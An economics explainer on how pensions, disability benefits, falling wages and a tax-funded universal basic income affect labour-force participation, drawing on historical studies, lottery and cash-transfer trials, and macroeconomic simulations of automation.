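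### Pensions that competed with wages

Old Age Assistance was one of the few payments in rich countries that were large compared with what recipients could earn. The United States created it in 1935 for poor people over 65. The federal government shared the cost, but each state set its own rules and amounts. By 1940 more than a fifth of Americans over 65 received it. The average payment was about $20 a month, roughly a quarter of a typical man's wages, but it ranged from less than $10 in parts of the South to nearly $40 in California.

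Daniel Fetter and Lee Lockwood (2018), in *Government Old-Age Support and Labor Supply*, used the full 1940 census and differences between states in the generosity of Old Age Assistance. Men's participation drops at around 65 for many reasons, but if the programme mattered, participation should drop further at the qualifying age in states with generous payments. They found that it did. They estimate that the programme lowered the participation rate of men aged 65 to 74 by 8.5 percentage points, more than half of the total fall during the 1930s. Only about a fifth of older people received the payment, so if nobody else changed their behaviour, roughly two in five recipients would have stayed in the labour force without it.

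The 8.5 points combine the effect of giving poor men money with the effect of an earnings test. Under Old Age Assistance, officials deducted a man's earnings from his payment, as in the earlier example of a strict means-tested top-up. An unconditional pension would probably have led fewer of the men who received assistance to stop working. But it would also have gone to better-off men and to those who kept working and never claimed, and some of them might then have retired.

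Evidence on older people who received money without an earnings test helps to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the test. Dora Costa (1995), in *Pensions and Retirement*, studied veterans of the Union army around 1900. They could keep their pensions whether or not they worked, and men in similar health received different amounts depending on whether they could trace their disability to the war. Costa estimated that a 1% larger pension raised the share of veterans out of the labour force by about 0.7%. Golosov and colleagues studied American lottery winners aged 62 to 64. Each $100,000 won made them about 5 percentage points more likely to have no earnings for at least a year, and the effect grew over time.

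By the formula above, $100,000 at age 63 is worth about $6,800 a year, a fifth of the average winner's pay. So a permanent payment worth a quarter of that pay would lead about 6 in 100 people of that age to stop working, even if they could keep every dollar they earned. That is a substantial effect, but far smaller than two in five. Old Age Assistance recipients were poorer and often closer to retiring, which explains some of the difference, and the earnings test probably explains much of the rest.

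### Whether small payments scale up

A UBI that paid each adult $12,000 a year for life would be worth about as much to a 44-year-old as a $295,000 lottery prize. If every dollar had the same effect, the Swedish results would imply that the share of people in work would fall by about 4 percentage points. The American results would imply a fall of 11 points for people of all incomes and 15 points for the poorest quarter. The OpenResearch trial, which paid the same annual amount for three years, found a fall of about 4 points.

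These straight-line estimates are fairly reliable for the American winners, whose average prize was already worth about $8,000 a year. They become misleading at much larger sums because earnings cannot fall below zero. Households that won less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 won, while those that won over a million cut theirs by less than $1. The Massachusetts estimate falls from about 10 cents per dollar to 5 if it includes the 43 largest winners. An average that includes a few very large prizes will therefore understate the response to a payment of ordinary size.

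Extrapolating from a very small payment can produce the opposite error. If a job has fixed hours, a worker leaves only when the payment passes a threshold. The care assistant in the earlier example, on $10 an hour with no work costs, keeps her 40-hour job until the transfer reaches about $547 a week. Raising her transfer from $500 to $550 would make her leave, while raising it from nothing to $50 would not. The Alaska dividend is too small to take many people past their thresholds, so multiplying its effect by six would be a poor guide to the effect of a payment six times as large.

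But people's thresholds differ, so the total response could still rise smoothly. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that small prizes had less effect per dollar than large ones. If anything, their estimates were 10% to 30% larger when they left out the largest prizes, though the difference could be due to chance.

Whether payments are permanent seems to matter less than one might expect for younger people on low incomes. Per dollar, they responded about as strongly to three years of payments as poorer lottery winners did to a prize for life. Permanence matters more near retirement, because a three-year payment can end before a 62-year-old's pension starts, while a lifelong one lets her stop working for good. In the American tax records, the share of lottery winners who had left work rose steadily over the five years after they won.

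All of these winners could have kept working for roughly the same pay as before. If wages were falling, the thresholds would fall too, as they do for the care assistant, and a given payment would lead more people to stop working.

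## Falling wages, disability benefits and the fall in participation

Unlike the lottery winners, many less-educated American men faced falling wages for much of the period after the early 1970s. The main federal disability benefit kept pace with the average wage during that time, and many of these men left the labour force. This is the closest historical case of a transfer that held its value while pay fell, though health, family life and the kinds of jobs available were also changing.

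### Less-educated men since the 1970s

In 1970, 96% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one. By 2023, the share had fallen to about 89%. The fall was steepest among men who had not finished high school, according to Current Population Survey figures in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (Autor and Duggan, 2003).

| Men aged | No high-school diploma, 1979 | No diploma, 1999 | Diploma or more, 1979 | Diploma or more, 1999 |
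|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–39 | 91.0% | 86.1% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| 40–54 | 86.5% | 76.3% | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| 55–64 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 79.0% | 71.2% |

Some of the fall among dropouts reflects a change in who dropped out. Dropouts made up 26% of the population in 1979 and 12% in 1998, and the people who still left school early probably had worse job prospects than earlier dropouts.

After 1999 the decline spread to men with a high-school diploma but no further education. The share of them with a job at ages 25 to 34 fell from 89% in 1999 to 82% in 2018, according to Abraham and Kearney's *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020). For college graduates of the same age it fell from 93% to 91%. Employment among men aged 25 to 54 dropped after all but one of the recessions since 1965 and never regained its earlier high before the next recession, according to the think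 tank Equitable Growth's *What's behind the decline in male labor force participation*.

### How much falling wages explain

The simplest explanation is that work paid less, so fewer men took it. Juhn (1992) tested this in *Decline of Male Labor Market Participation*, using survey data on men of prime working age from 1967 to 1987. Juhn measured how much more often well-paid men worked than badly paid men, then used that relationship to predict how actual changes in wages would affect employment. For example, if 85% of men who can earn $12 an hour have jobs, and 80% of those who can earn $10, then a pay cut from $12 to $10 should lower employment among the first group by five percentage points. Changes in wages did not explain the first drop in employment, from the late 1960s to the early 1970s, which Juhn attributed entirely to men being less willing to work. They predicted most of the decline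 after that.

Juhn, Murphy and Topel had reached a similar conclusion in 1991. They argued that employers wanted fewer low-skilled men, that wages fell as a result, and that men's willingness to work at any given wage stayed about the same. Abraham and Kearney cite later work by Robert Moffitt, who found that falling wages could explain much of the drop in employment between 1999 and 2007 among men, married women and single women without children. Single mothers' wages rose over those years, so wages cannot explain why fewer of them worked.

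The size of the wage effect depends on the wage elasticity of participation, which is the percentage change in the share of people participating when wages change by 1%. *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference between Micro and Macro Elasticities?* (Chetty, Guren and colleagues, 2013) collects nine elasticity estimates for whether people work at all, with an average of 0.25. The lowest, 0.13, comes from Juhn, Murphy and Topel's data on American men, and the highest, 0.43, is for single American women. An estimate for British men with little education is 0.40.

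Autor and Duggan estimate that the typical wage a male high-school dropout could earn fell by about 17% between 1984 and 1998. Participation among male dropouts aged 40 to 54 fell by 8.7 percentage points, or about 10%, between 1984 and 1999. If falling wages had been the only cause, the participation elasticity would have been about 0.6, higher than any of the nine estimates. As a rough calculation, an elasticity of 0.25 implies that the fall in wages accounts for about 3.6 of the 8.7 points. Elasticities from 0.13 to 0.43 give a range of 1.9 to 6.2 points.

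Binder and Bound (2019) report in *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* that hourly pay for the typical man aged 25 to 54 with only a high-school diploma fell by 18.2% between 1973 and 2015. Nearly all such men were in the labour force in the late 1960s, but only 85.3% were by 2015. Binder and Bound conclude that falling demand for workers cannot reasonably explain these declines if men's willingness to work stayed the same. They suggest that workers adjust slowly and painfully when an industry declines. They also point to the decline of stable marriage among less-educated men, which leaves fewer of them with a family to support.

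The pattern across groups also suggests that wages were not the only factor. Among all men aged 25 to 54, wages near the bottom of the scale were about 9% higher in 1998 than in 1984, because of strong growth in the late 1990s. Yet participation among men aged 40 to 54 with at least a diploma fell by 3.1 points. Among dropouts under 40, participation fell by only two points between 1984 and 1999, much less than among dropouts in their forties and early fifties. Older men had better access to disability insurance, which is one alternative to a wage.

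Abraham and Kearney reviewed the causes of the fall in employment between 1999 and 2018. Of those they could measure, imports from China and industrial robots, which both reduce demand for workers, mattered most. They rank disability programmes lower but call them "not inconsequential". They warn against treating these as separate causes, because without disability benefits, fewer of the workers who lost jobs to imports would probably have left the labour force. Benefits might also have had less effect if low-paid work had been easier to find.

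### A benefit that grew relative to pay

Social Security Disability Insurance pays people with a work record whose medical condition stops them from doing any substantial work. In 1999 an applicant who earned more than $500 a month was automatically ineligible. Recipients get a monthly payment and public health insurance until they recover, return to work, die or reach retirement age. Unlike a basic income, the programme requires both a medical condition and very low earnings.

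The benefit formula made payments more generous for low-paid workers without any decision by Congress. It replaces 90% of the first slice of a person's average past earnings, 32% of the next slice and 15% of the rest. The programme raises both past earnings and the slice limits in line with average wages across the economy.

Suppose the first slice ends at $500 a month and the second at $3,000, close to the 1999 limits. A warehouse worker who has always earned $1,500 a month would receive 0.9 × $500 + 0.32 × $1,000 = $770, or 51% of his pay. Suppose average wages then rise by 20% while his own pay falls by 20%, to $1,200. If he claims soon afterwards, his past earnings count as $1,800 a month and the first slice ends at $600. He would receive 0.9 × $600 + 0.32 × $1,200 = $924, or 77% of his current pay.

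Between 1979 and the late 1990s, the earnings of men without a diploma who worked full-time all year fell by about 19% after inflation, while the average wage used in the disability benefit formula rose by about 22%. The table shows Autor and Duggan's calculations of the share of current earnings that disability insurance would have replaced for men aged 55 to 61.

| Position in the pay distribution | 1979 | 1999 |
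|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 52% | 74% |
| 25th percentile | 45% | 54% |
| Median | 37% | 47% |
| 90th percentile | 20% | 24% |

If health insurance and a job's fringe benefits are also counted, the share at the 10th percentile rose from 67% to 104%, so the lowest-paid men in this age group could be about as well off on disability insurance as in work. For men in their thirties at the same percentile, the cash share rose only from 46% to 54%.

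Congress also made it easier to qualify in 1984. In the early 1980s the government had reviewed recipients' health more often and stopped the benefits of more than 380,000 people, 40% of those it reviewed. This led to a public outcry, during which 17 states refused to carry out reviews. The 1984 rules required officials to give more weight to pain, to how well people with a mental illness could function at work, and to evidence from the applicant's own doctor. The number of recipients rose to 5.3 million by 2001, or 3.7% of adults aged 25 to 64. Back pain and similar conditions, together with mental disorders, accounted for 30% of new awards in 1983 and 46% in 1999.

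### From losing a job to leaving the labour force

A person with a job must give up her pay to apply for disability insurance, and the application may fail. Someone who has just lost her job gives up much less. In Autor and Duggan's model, a worker can quit at once and apply, keep working and apply only if she loses her job, or look for another job whenever she loses one. The model predicts that higher benefits or a better chance of approval will increase the number of people who would apply after losing a job more than the number who would quit. Poor job prospects add to this effect.

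Autor and Duggan tested the effect of benefits by comparing states. The national benefit formula replaces a larger share of pay where wages are low. In 1978 it replaced 18% of a typical man's pay in Alaska and 38% in South Carolina. The disability rolls shrank most in the states with the highest replacement rates when the government tightened the rules, and grew most in the same states when it loosened them. Both times, participation among high-school dropouts moved in the opposite direction to the rolls, while participation among people with a diploma barely changed.

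The simple correlations are very large. For each additional adult per 1,000 in a state who joined the disability rolls, about six more in every 1,000 male dropouts were out of the labour force. Male dropouts made up a quarter of recipients, which implies that only about three in every 1,000 male dropouts joined the rolls. The rest of those who left the labour force may have applied and been rejected, or the same local economic problems may have both raised claims and driven people out of work.

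The second test measured how disability applications responded to job losses. Autor and Duggan predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries and how those industries fared in the rest of the country, so that local workers' own decisions would not affect the measure. Between 1978 and 1984, a predicted 1% fall in employment led to about 1.3 extra applications per 1,000 adults over the whole period. In their main comparison, the response was roughly three times as large after 1984, though the increase was smaller when calculated over shorter periods.

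Dropouts' participation also became more sensitive to falls in their employment after the 1984 reform. Before the reform, when the number of dropouts with jobs fell by 100, about 46 more were out of the labour force and 54 more were unemployed. Afterwards, nearly all of the fall was matched by a rise in the number out of the labour force. This does not mean that everyone who lost a job stopped looking for work, because the data compare totals three years apart. They miss people who found new work quickly, and they include people who would otherwise have returned to the labour force.

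Autor and Duggan then estimated what this did to the official unemployment rate. The typical dropout in 1984 worked in an industry whose share of total employment shrank by 8.53% over the next 14 years. They estimated that for each 1% of shrinkage, about 0.34 more dropouts in every 100 now left the labour force instead of becoming unemployed. Without the change, 8.53 × 0.34 = 2.9 more dropouts in every 100 would have been unemployed in 1998. Dropouts were 12.1% of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3% of adults that age were in the labour force, so the unemployment rate would have been 2.9 × 0.121 ÷ 0.803 = 0.44 points higher than the actual 3.4%. An earlier version, *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment* (Autor and Duggan, 2001), put the effect at two-thirds of a point.

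These estimates combine the effects of looser medical rules and higher payments relative to wages, which Autor and Duggan could not separate. Only the effect of higher payments is relevant to a basic income. Autor and Duggan regard falling wages as part of the same process, since lower pay was one reason benefits replaced a larger share of wages.

### Coal counties and Vietnam veterans

Changes in local pay that are unrelated to workers' health or benefit rules give a cleaner test. The coal boom of the 1970s raised earnings in American mining areas, and the bust of the 1980s lowered them. Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, found that disability payments moved in the opposite direction to earnings. When local earnings fell by 10%, disability insurance payments rose by 3% to 4%, and payments from Supplemental Security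 Income, a means-tested programme for disabled people with little money, rose by 4% to 7%. People responded much more to lasting changes in the local economy than to temporary ones, as one would expect if applying takes time and effort. A worker who thinks the mine will reopen has less reason to apply than one who thinks it has closed for good. Workers who lose their jobs to machines would likewise have more reason to apply if they thought the loss was permanent.

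Even so, few people are involved. If 4% of adults receive disability insurance and local earnings fall by 30%, these estimates imply that payments would rise by 11% to 15%. If all of that rise came from new recipients, they would make up about 0.5% of adults.

Disability payments to former soldiers are closer to a basic income, because most recipients can keep them while working. They range from a little over $100 a month for a mild disability to more than $2,500 for a total one, in 2010 dollars. In *The Impact of Disability Benefits on Labor Supply*, Autor, Duggan and colleagues (2016) studied a 2001 decision by the Department of Veterans Affairs to accept type 2 diabetes as a service-related condition for veterans who had been in Vietnam, where the US military had sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange. The change did not cover veterans who had served elsewhere in the same years, so they made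 a good comparison group.

Receiving the payments lowered veterans' participation by an estimated 18 percentage points. Their total income still rose on average, because the payments exceeded the earnings they lost. The effect is more than four times the fall in employment in the OpenResearch trial, but the veterans were mostly in their fifties, many had health problems, and their payments could last for life. Some with severe disabilities could also get the highest payment only if they could not hold a steady job. A basic income would probably reduce participation less among healthy 30-year-olds.

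### How much disability benefits can explain

Donald Parsons argued in 1980 that rising disability benefits explained much of the fall in participation among men in their late forties and early fifties. John Bound replied in 1989 with a study of men who had been refused benefits. Fewer than half of them were working, although they were healthier on average than the men who received benefits. Bound concluded that most recipients would not have worked even without the programme.

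Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, improved on this comparison by comparing applicants whose claims went to stricter or more lenient officials, largely by chance. For about 23% of applicants, the result depended on which official decided the claim. These applicants would have been 28 percentage points more likely to work if they had not received benefits. The effect was about 50 points for those with the mildest conditions and close to zero for those with the most severe.

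These results put a rough limit on how much the programme can explain. Among male dropouts aged 40 to 54, the share on disability insurance rose by 5.3 points between 1984 and 1999. If benefits kept 28% of these extra recipients out of work, they account for 1.5 points of the 8.7-point fall in participation, or about 2.7 points if the share was 50%. The true figure could be higher, because rejected applicants have often been out of work for months and may struggle to return.

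Estimates based on how generous benefits are give a somewhat larger share for older men. Such estimates are hard to make in the United States, because a worker's benefit depends on past earnings, and people who earned more may also like working more. Jonathan Gruber therefore used Canada, where benefits rose by 36% in January 1987 everywhere except Quebec. His results implied that a 10% higher benefit raises the share of men out of the labour force by about 3%. If dropouts aged 55 to 64 responded in the same way, the increase in benefits relative to pay between 1979 and 1999 would account for two to five points of their 11-point fall in participation. The lower figure uses the increase for men at the 25th percentile of pay, and the upper figure uses the much larger increase at the 10th percentile.

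Most men outside the labour force did not receive the benefit. Among male dropouts aged 40 to 64 who were neither working nor looking for work in 1999, slightly more than 40% were on disability insurance. Autor and Duggan expected the rolls to grow by another 40% relative to the population over the following decade. The rolls grew to just under 9 million disabled workers in 2014, then fell to about 7.3 million by 2023. Over those nine years, participation among men aged 25 to 54 rose by only about one percentage point. This is a weak test, because many recipients left the rolls when they reached retirement age, but the small rise is hard to reconcile with disability insurance being the main cause of the fall in participation.

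### What happened to workers who did routine jobs

Some workers whose jobs disappeared took worse-paid ones instead of leaving the labour force. In *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2020) measured how many did each, focusing on routine occupations, such as assembly and clerical work, in which people follow set procedures that machines can often take over. They used survey data from 1984–89 to train an algorithm to predict a person's occupation from age, education, sex and race, then used it to find similar people in later years. They did this rather than follow individual workers because people move into management as they age, and young people who would once have taken routine jobs never appear among the old routine workers. The table shows what men of the types that used to do routine or low-paid manual work were doing.

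| Men of these types | 1989 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In routine work | 67% | 57% |
| In low-paid manual or service work | 11% | 15% |
| Unemployed | 5% | 4% |
| Out of the labour force | 17% | 24% |

The share in routine work fell by ten percentage points. Moves out of the labour force account for about two-thirds of the fall, and moves into low-paid work for the rest. The group's unemployment rate was 6% in both years. Routine work also shrank among women of the same types between 2001 and 2017, with a similar split. In the model used to simulate a basic income, automation accounts for about half of the decline in routine work.

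Grouping people by schooling is a weak method if automation also changes how long they stay in education. In the 2021 version of the paper, Jaimovich and colleagues therefore also compared men aged about 29 by their aptitude test scores. Among those in the second to fourth deciles, the share in routine work fell by 16% between 1989–90 and 2012–13. Only about half of that fall was matched by a rise in non-employment, and the other half by a rise in low-paid manual work. Younger men seem more willing than older men to take a worse job.

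Neither comparison shows what would have happened under a basic income, which would have gone both to the men who left work and to those who took cleaning or kitchen jobs. The men who left had to manage on the limited support available, and those who took the jobs may have done so because they had no other income.

### A fall in wages and a basic income together

A simple calculation illustrates how the two pressures could combine, though it is not a forecast. Suppose 75% of a group of adults participate and their average income is $30,000 a year, all from work. Wages fall by 30%, and the government pays each person $12,000 a year. The income elasticity of participation is −0.16, from the September 2025 results of the OpenResearch trial, and the wage elasticity is assumed to be 0.25.

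- *Wage fall alone.* Participation falls by 0.25 × 30% = 7.5%, to 75% × 0.925 = 69.4%.
- *Transfer alone.* The payment is 40% of income, so participation falls by 0.16 × 40% = 6.4%, to 70.2%.
- *Both together.* Income from work is now $21,000, so the same payment is 57% of it. The payment lowers participation by 0.16 × 57% = 9.1%, and the result is 75% × 0.925 × 0.909 = 63.0%.

The payment lowers participation by 4.8 points at the old wage and 6.3 points at the new one. If the government also cut the payment by 30%, to keep it at 40% of income, participation would be 64.9%. Keeping the payment fixed while wages fall leaves participation about two points lower here than cutting it in proportion. Disability insurance went further than a fixed payment for low-paid men, because its payments rose in value while their pay fell.

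The total depends more on the wage elasticity, for which Chetty and colleagues' collection gives a range.

| Wage elasticity | Wage fall alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| 0.25 | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.43 | 65.3% | 59.4% |

With a wage elasticity of 0.25 and the newer income elasticity of −0.19, the joint result is 61.8%. With an income elasticity of −0.1, near the top of the range in older research, it is 65.4%. The OpenResearch elasticities are for employment, so they probably overstate the effect on participation.

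The calculation also treats each elasticity as fixed. If people behave like the care assistant, who cut her hours after a pay cut only when she had a large transfer, a wage elasticity measured among workers with little other income would understate the response of workers with a basic income. A general fall in wages could weaken that response, since it would also reduce partners' pay and many households would need a second earner. Taxes to fund the transfer would further reduce the gain from work.

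The payment lowers participation more when wages fall further. If wages fell by 60%, the $12,000 would equal what the average person could earn. By the same method, the wage fall alone would leave participation at 63.8% and the two together at 53.6%, so the payment would lower participation by about ten percentage points instead of five. Researchers measured both elasticities among people facing much smaller changes, and few studies examine transfers nearly as large as a wage.

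## Models of a tax-funded basic income for a whole economy

Residents of a country with a basic income would have to pay for it through taxes, unlike lottery winners and trial recipients. These taxes would change what residents gain from working, how much they save and what employers can pay. Economists study these effects by simulating economies with many different kinds of people.

### What $12,000 for every adult would cost

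In 2022 the United States had about 260 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 would have cost $3.1 trillion. That was about half of all federal spending and 12.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced that year. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*, put the share of US income that goes to labour at 65.9%. The other 34.1% goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. The extra tax rate is the cost divided by the share of income that the government taxes:

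- Tax on all labour income: 12.2 ÷ 65.9 = 18.5%
- Tax on all capital income: 12.2 ÷ 34.1 = 35.8%

These rates come on top of existing taxes. With the labour tax, a worker earning about $65,000 a year would pay as much in the new tax as she received in basic income. About half of capital income goes to replacing worn-out equipment and buildings, and if owners could deduct that cost, the capital tax would have to be about 70%.

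Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, which raises the labour tax rate needed to fund a UBI and lowers the capital tax rate needed. The table holds the UBI at 12.2% of GDP and uses the income shares from simulations by Benzell and colleagues.

| US economy | Labour's share of income | Extra tax if only labour pays | Extra tax if only capital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 65.9% | 18.5% | 35.8% |
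| 2050, automation at its past pace | 63.1% | 19.3% | 33.1% |
| 2050, automation ten times faster | 37.9% | 32.2% | 19.6% |

The sums assume that nobody changes their behaviour. If existing taxes already take 25% of labour income and the new tax leads people to earn 10% less, the tax rate has to rise by 23.3 percentage points instead of 18.5, because the smaller total earnings have to fund both the UBI and everything the old taxes paid for.

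Capital is even harder to tax, because investors can move it abroad. A simple calculation suggests that an extra 15% tax on capital income would fund a UBI of 5% of GDP. Benzell and colleagues found that raising that much would require a corporate tax rate of nearly 100% or a capital income tax rate above 40%. In their model, interest rates fall over time, which leaves less capital income to tax, and investors put less money into the United States as its taxes rise.

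### How economists build a model economy

Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, built a model of the US economy in roughly these steps:

1. They created simulated people who differ in productivity, which sets their pay and changes at random, and in savings. Nobody can borrow. Each person also has her own cost of joining the labour force, which stands for everything that makes work unattractive to her.
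2. Each person decides whether to join the labour force and how much to save in case she loses her job or her pay falls.
3. Firms rent capital, which comes from people's savings, and bargain with workers over pay. The government taxes, pays benefits and has to balance its budget.
4. The researchers adjusted the model until it matched American data, including an unemployment rate of 5.8% and a 36% chance each month that an unemployed person finds a job. For the response to benefits they drew on Gruber's Canadian study.
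5. They compared the model with facts they had not used to build it. It reproduces the small response to Alaska's dividend, but the richest fifth own 70% of wealth in the model and 83% in reality.
6. They added a UBI, raised taxes until the budget balanced and let everyone choose again. Those choices alter wages, interest rates and tax revenue, so the computer repeats the calculation until nothing changes any more.

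The model covers people who are fairly attached to work. It excludes students, early retirees and married people at home who receive no benefits, and 90% of the people who remain are in the labour force. People in the model choose at the start of adult life whether to join the labour force, and those who join cannot leave later. The model is therefore better suited to estimating how many young people would never join than how many 55-year-olds would quit after a pay cut.

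### Why participation falls

If existing benefits stay in place, a UBI worth 10% of GDP per person, about $640 a month in 2022, lowers labour-force participation by 14%, or roughly 12 percentage points. The unemployment rate rises by only 0.13 percentage points. The tax rate on the average earner rises by 26 percentage points, compared with about 14 in a simple calculation like the one above.

To separate the causes, Jaimovich and colleagues ran the model again as if the money came from outside the economy, as it does in Alaska.

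| Effect of a UBI worth 10% of GDP | Funded by taxes on labour | Funded by a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | −18% | −5.5% |
| Capital | −28% | −10% |
| Participation | −14% | about −3% |

The last figure is calculated from their results for capital, which falls by 10% in total and 7% per worker. Jaimovich and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the damage to taxes, and by these numbers the share is slightly higher for participation.

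The rest has two causes. People who can count on a basic income save less for emergencies, so firms have less capital. In this model, 7% less capital per worker reduces output per worker by about 2%, and wages fall with it. The UBI also makes it easier to live without a job, which is the income effect from the cash trials. Jaimovich and colleagues rank this effect as the least important of the three causes.

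The windfall result fits the trial evidence. The payment is worth about 21% of the median wage, so the OpenResearch trial's elasticity of −0.16 implies a fall in participation of about 3.4%.

The model's estimate of how much taxes lower participation looks high. The average earner in the model takes home 90 cents of each dollar before the UBI and 64 cents afterwards, a cut of 29%. The taxes lower participation by about 11%, which implies a wage elasticity of nearly 0.4. With an elasticity of 0.25, the average in Chetty and colleagues' collection, the taxes would lower participation by about 7%. The total fall would then be about 10% instead of 14%, still mostly because of taxes.

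The outcome reverses if the UBI replaces benefits that people lose when they take a job. Jaimovich and colleagues simulated a UBI that first replaces food stamps, welfare and Supplemental Security Income, which make up about a third of the benefits in the model. People outside the labour force receive no less than before, but those who join it now keep the money. Participation rises until the UBI reaches about 4.5% of GDP per person, and falls once the UBI is much larger.

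Combined with benefit cuts, a UBI of 5.3% of GDP, about $340 a month, raises GDP by 2% in the long run. Average welfare rises by 12%, or by 7% counting the years of adjustment. Economists measure this gain as the percentage change in lifetime spending that would leave people equally well off. Highly productive workers with little wealth lose, because they pay most of the extra tax. Without the benefit cuts, only a UBI of around 1% of GDP raises average welfare, and only by 0.3%.

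These models treat each person as deciding alone. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, instead gives each worker a belief about how other people respond to her own hours. A tax takes part of everyone's wages and shares it out equally. Weston proved that more redistribution leads a worker to work less if she expects a weak response, but more if she expects a strong enough one, because her effort then seems to bring in other people's contributions too. The proof is purely mathematical, and Weston did not estimate which case is realistic.

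### The loss to later generations

Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, modelled an economy in which parents choose how much to invest in a child's skills and how much money to pass on, and the child then chooses whether to go to college. Every adult in the model receives the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a higher tax on labour income. In the long run, this lowers GDP by almost 20%. About half of the fall comes from a smaller stock of capital, and the rest from people working less and having fewer skills.

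Average welfare falls by 6% for people who are adults when the payments begin, and by 22% for people born into the new economy. A higher tax on earnings makes skills less rewarding, so parents invest less in them and fewer children go to college. Parents also save less and pass less on to their children. The first generation to grow up entirely under the UBI suffers 57% of the long-run loss.

When Daruich and Fernández kept children's skills fixed, the long-run loss halved, while the loss to living adults barely changed. When they instead kept the capital stock and the interest rate fixed, the long-run loss was even smaller and living adults gained. Revenue from capital no longer fell, so the tax on labour did not have to rise as much.

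In an earlier version of the paper, Daruich and Fernández found that older people gained from a UBI while younger people and future generations lost. Hansak (2023), in *Quantifying the Effects of Basic Income Programs in the Presence of Automation*, found a similar conflict in a different model. Most current workers would vote for a UBI, but most would rather be born into an economy without one. People who already have their education can collect the payment immediately, while the fall in college attendance reduces output only gradually.

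There is little direct evidence on how parents would respond over decades. Daruich and Fernández checked that their model matched the responses of lottery winners and the effect of extra family income on children's development, but no experiment has tested a permanent tax increase on parents. In the Seattle and Denver trials, the payments had no significant effect on recipients' children, but those families did not face a permanent tax increase either.

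The losses were smaller but did not disappear in a version of the model where people responded less to taxes, or in another where job loss was more frequent, to represent automation. Daruich told Stanford Social Innovation Review that targeted spending, such as high-quality early education, is much more likely to reduce inequality effectively than cash for everyone.

### Wages and automation when people stop working

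When people leave work, employers may have to pay the remaining workers more, as some did in Dauphin. Models differ on whether this happens in the long run. In the 2023 model, a smaller workforce does not raise wages, because firms end up with proportionally less capital. Wages fall because people save less. In the 2021 automation model by Jaimovich and colleagues, wages for low-skilled work rise when fewer people do it, which gives firms more reason to automate.

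In the automation model, people without a degree differ in how good they are at routine and manual jobs, and they choose a routine job, a manual job or not working. Graduates always work, and they own the firms. Firms can buy machines that replace routine workers and make graduates more productive. When the price of those machines falls by 68%, as the price of computing equipment did between 1989 and 2017, workers who stay in routine jobs lose 9.4% of their welfare and graduates gain 27%.

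Jaimovich and colleagues then tested five policies with the same total cost, each funded by a tax on graduates. The model has no unemployment, so the nearest equivalent to unemployment benefit is a higher payment to everyone outside the labour force. The table shows long-run changes, except that the welfare figures also include the years of adjustment.

| Policy | Number out of the labour force | GDP | Automation equipment | Average welfare |
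|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining non-workers for manual jobs | −4.8% | +0.7% | +0.5% | +0.06% |
| Retraining routine workers as graduates | −1.7% | +0.4% | +3.0% | +0.14% |
| UBI | +0.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% | +0.17% |
| Higher payments to non-workers | +3.0% | −0.5% | +0.4% | +0.33% |
| Lower taxes on workers without a degree | −0.8% | 0.0% | −0.3% | +0.10% |

Retraining raises participation and GDP the most, but newly trained workers push manual wages down by 2.2%, and people already in manual jobs lose about 2.3% of their welfare. The higher payments to non-workers reduce GDP but raise average welfare the most, because the money goes to the poorest people in the model. The retraining result depends heavily on one study, which found that a US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade raised participants' productivity by about 14%.

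When payments to non-workers rise, some people leave the labour force and low-skilled labour becomes scarcer. Routine wages rise by 0.6%, and firms install more machines, which take over some of the remaining routine work. Under the UBI, routine wages rise by only 0.1%. Graduates work less because of the higher tax, and the machines are less useful without them, so firms automate slightly less. The UBI is tiny, 0.13% of GDP per person, or about $80 a year, so the experiment is weak evidence about a payment that people could live on.

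Hansak found a much larger reduction in automation. In that model, robots compete only with workers who don't have a degree. A larger UBI makes a degree less attractive, so more people look for jobs that robots could do. Unemployed people also search harder, because they keep the UBI when they find work. Firms can fill vacancies more easily, so they buy fewer robots and employment rises. However, output and average consumption fall, partly because fewer people have degrees.

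### Simulations in which people gain

Benzell and colleagues simulated automation in 17 world regions, with three skill groups and 101 generations alive at once. Without a UBI, low-skilled Americans born in 2020 are 12.8% worse off than they would have been without automation, and high-skilled Americans are 24.2% better off. A UBI that grows to 5.1% of GDP in 2050, about $650 a month per adult in 2017 dollars, leaves low-skilled workers about as well off as they would have been without automation and everyone else better off. Ye and Benzell, in *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, presented this as a policy proposal. ("Pareto-improving" means that some people gain and nobody loses.)

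The gain is measured against a world without automation. GDP in 2050 is 2.3% lower than with automation and no UBI, and high-skilled workers born that year gain 4.5% instead of 24.2%. The scheme therefore shares out the gains from automation but lowers total output.

The government borrows to pay for the UBI for the first 20 years, which spares people close to retirement from tax increases, and government debt rises to 151% of GDP. Income taxes then rise by 10 to 14 percentage points for high-skilled workers and 3.5 to 5 points for middle-skilled ones. The plan is affordable partly because the model's interest rate falls from 6% in 2017 to about 3% in 2050. If rates stayed higher, the debt would cost more and taxes would have to rise further.

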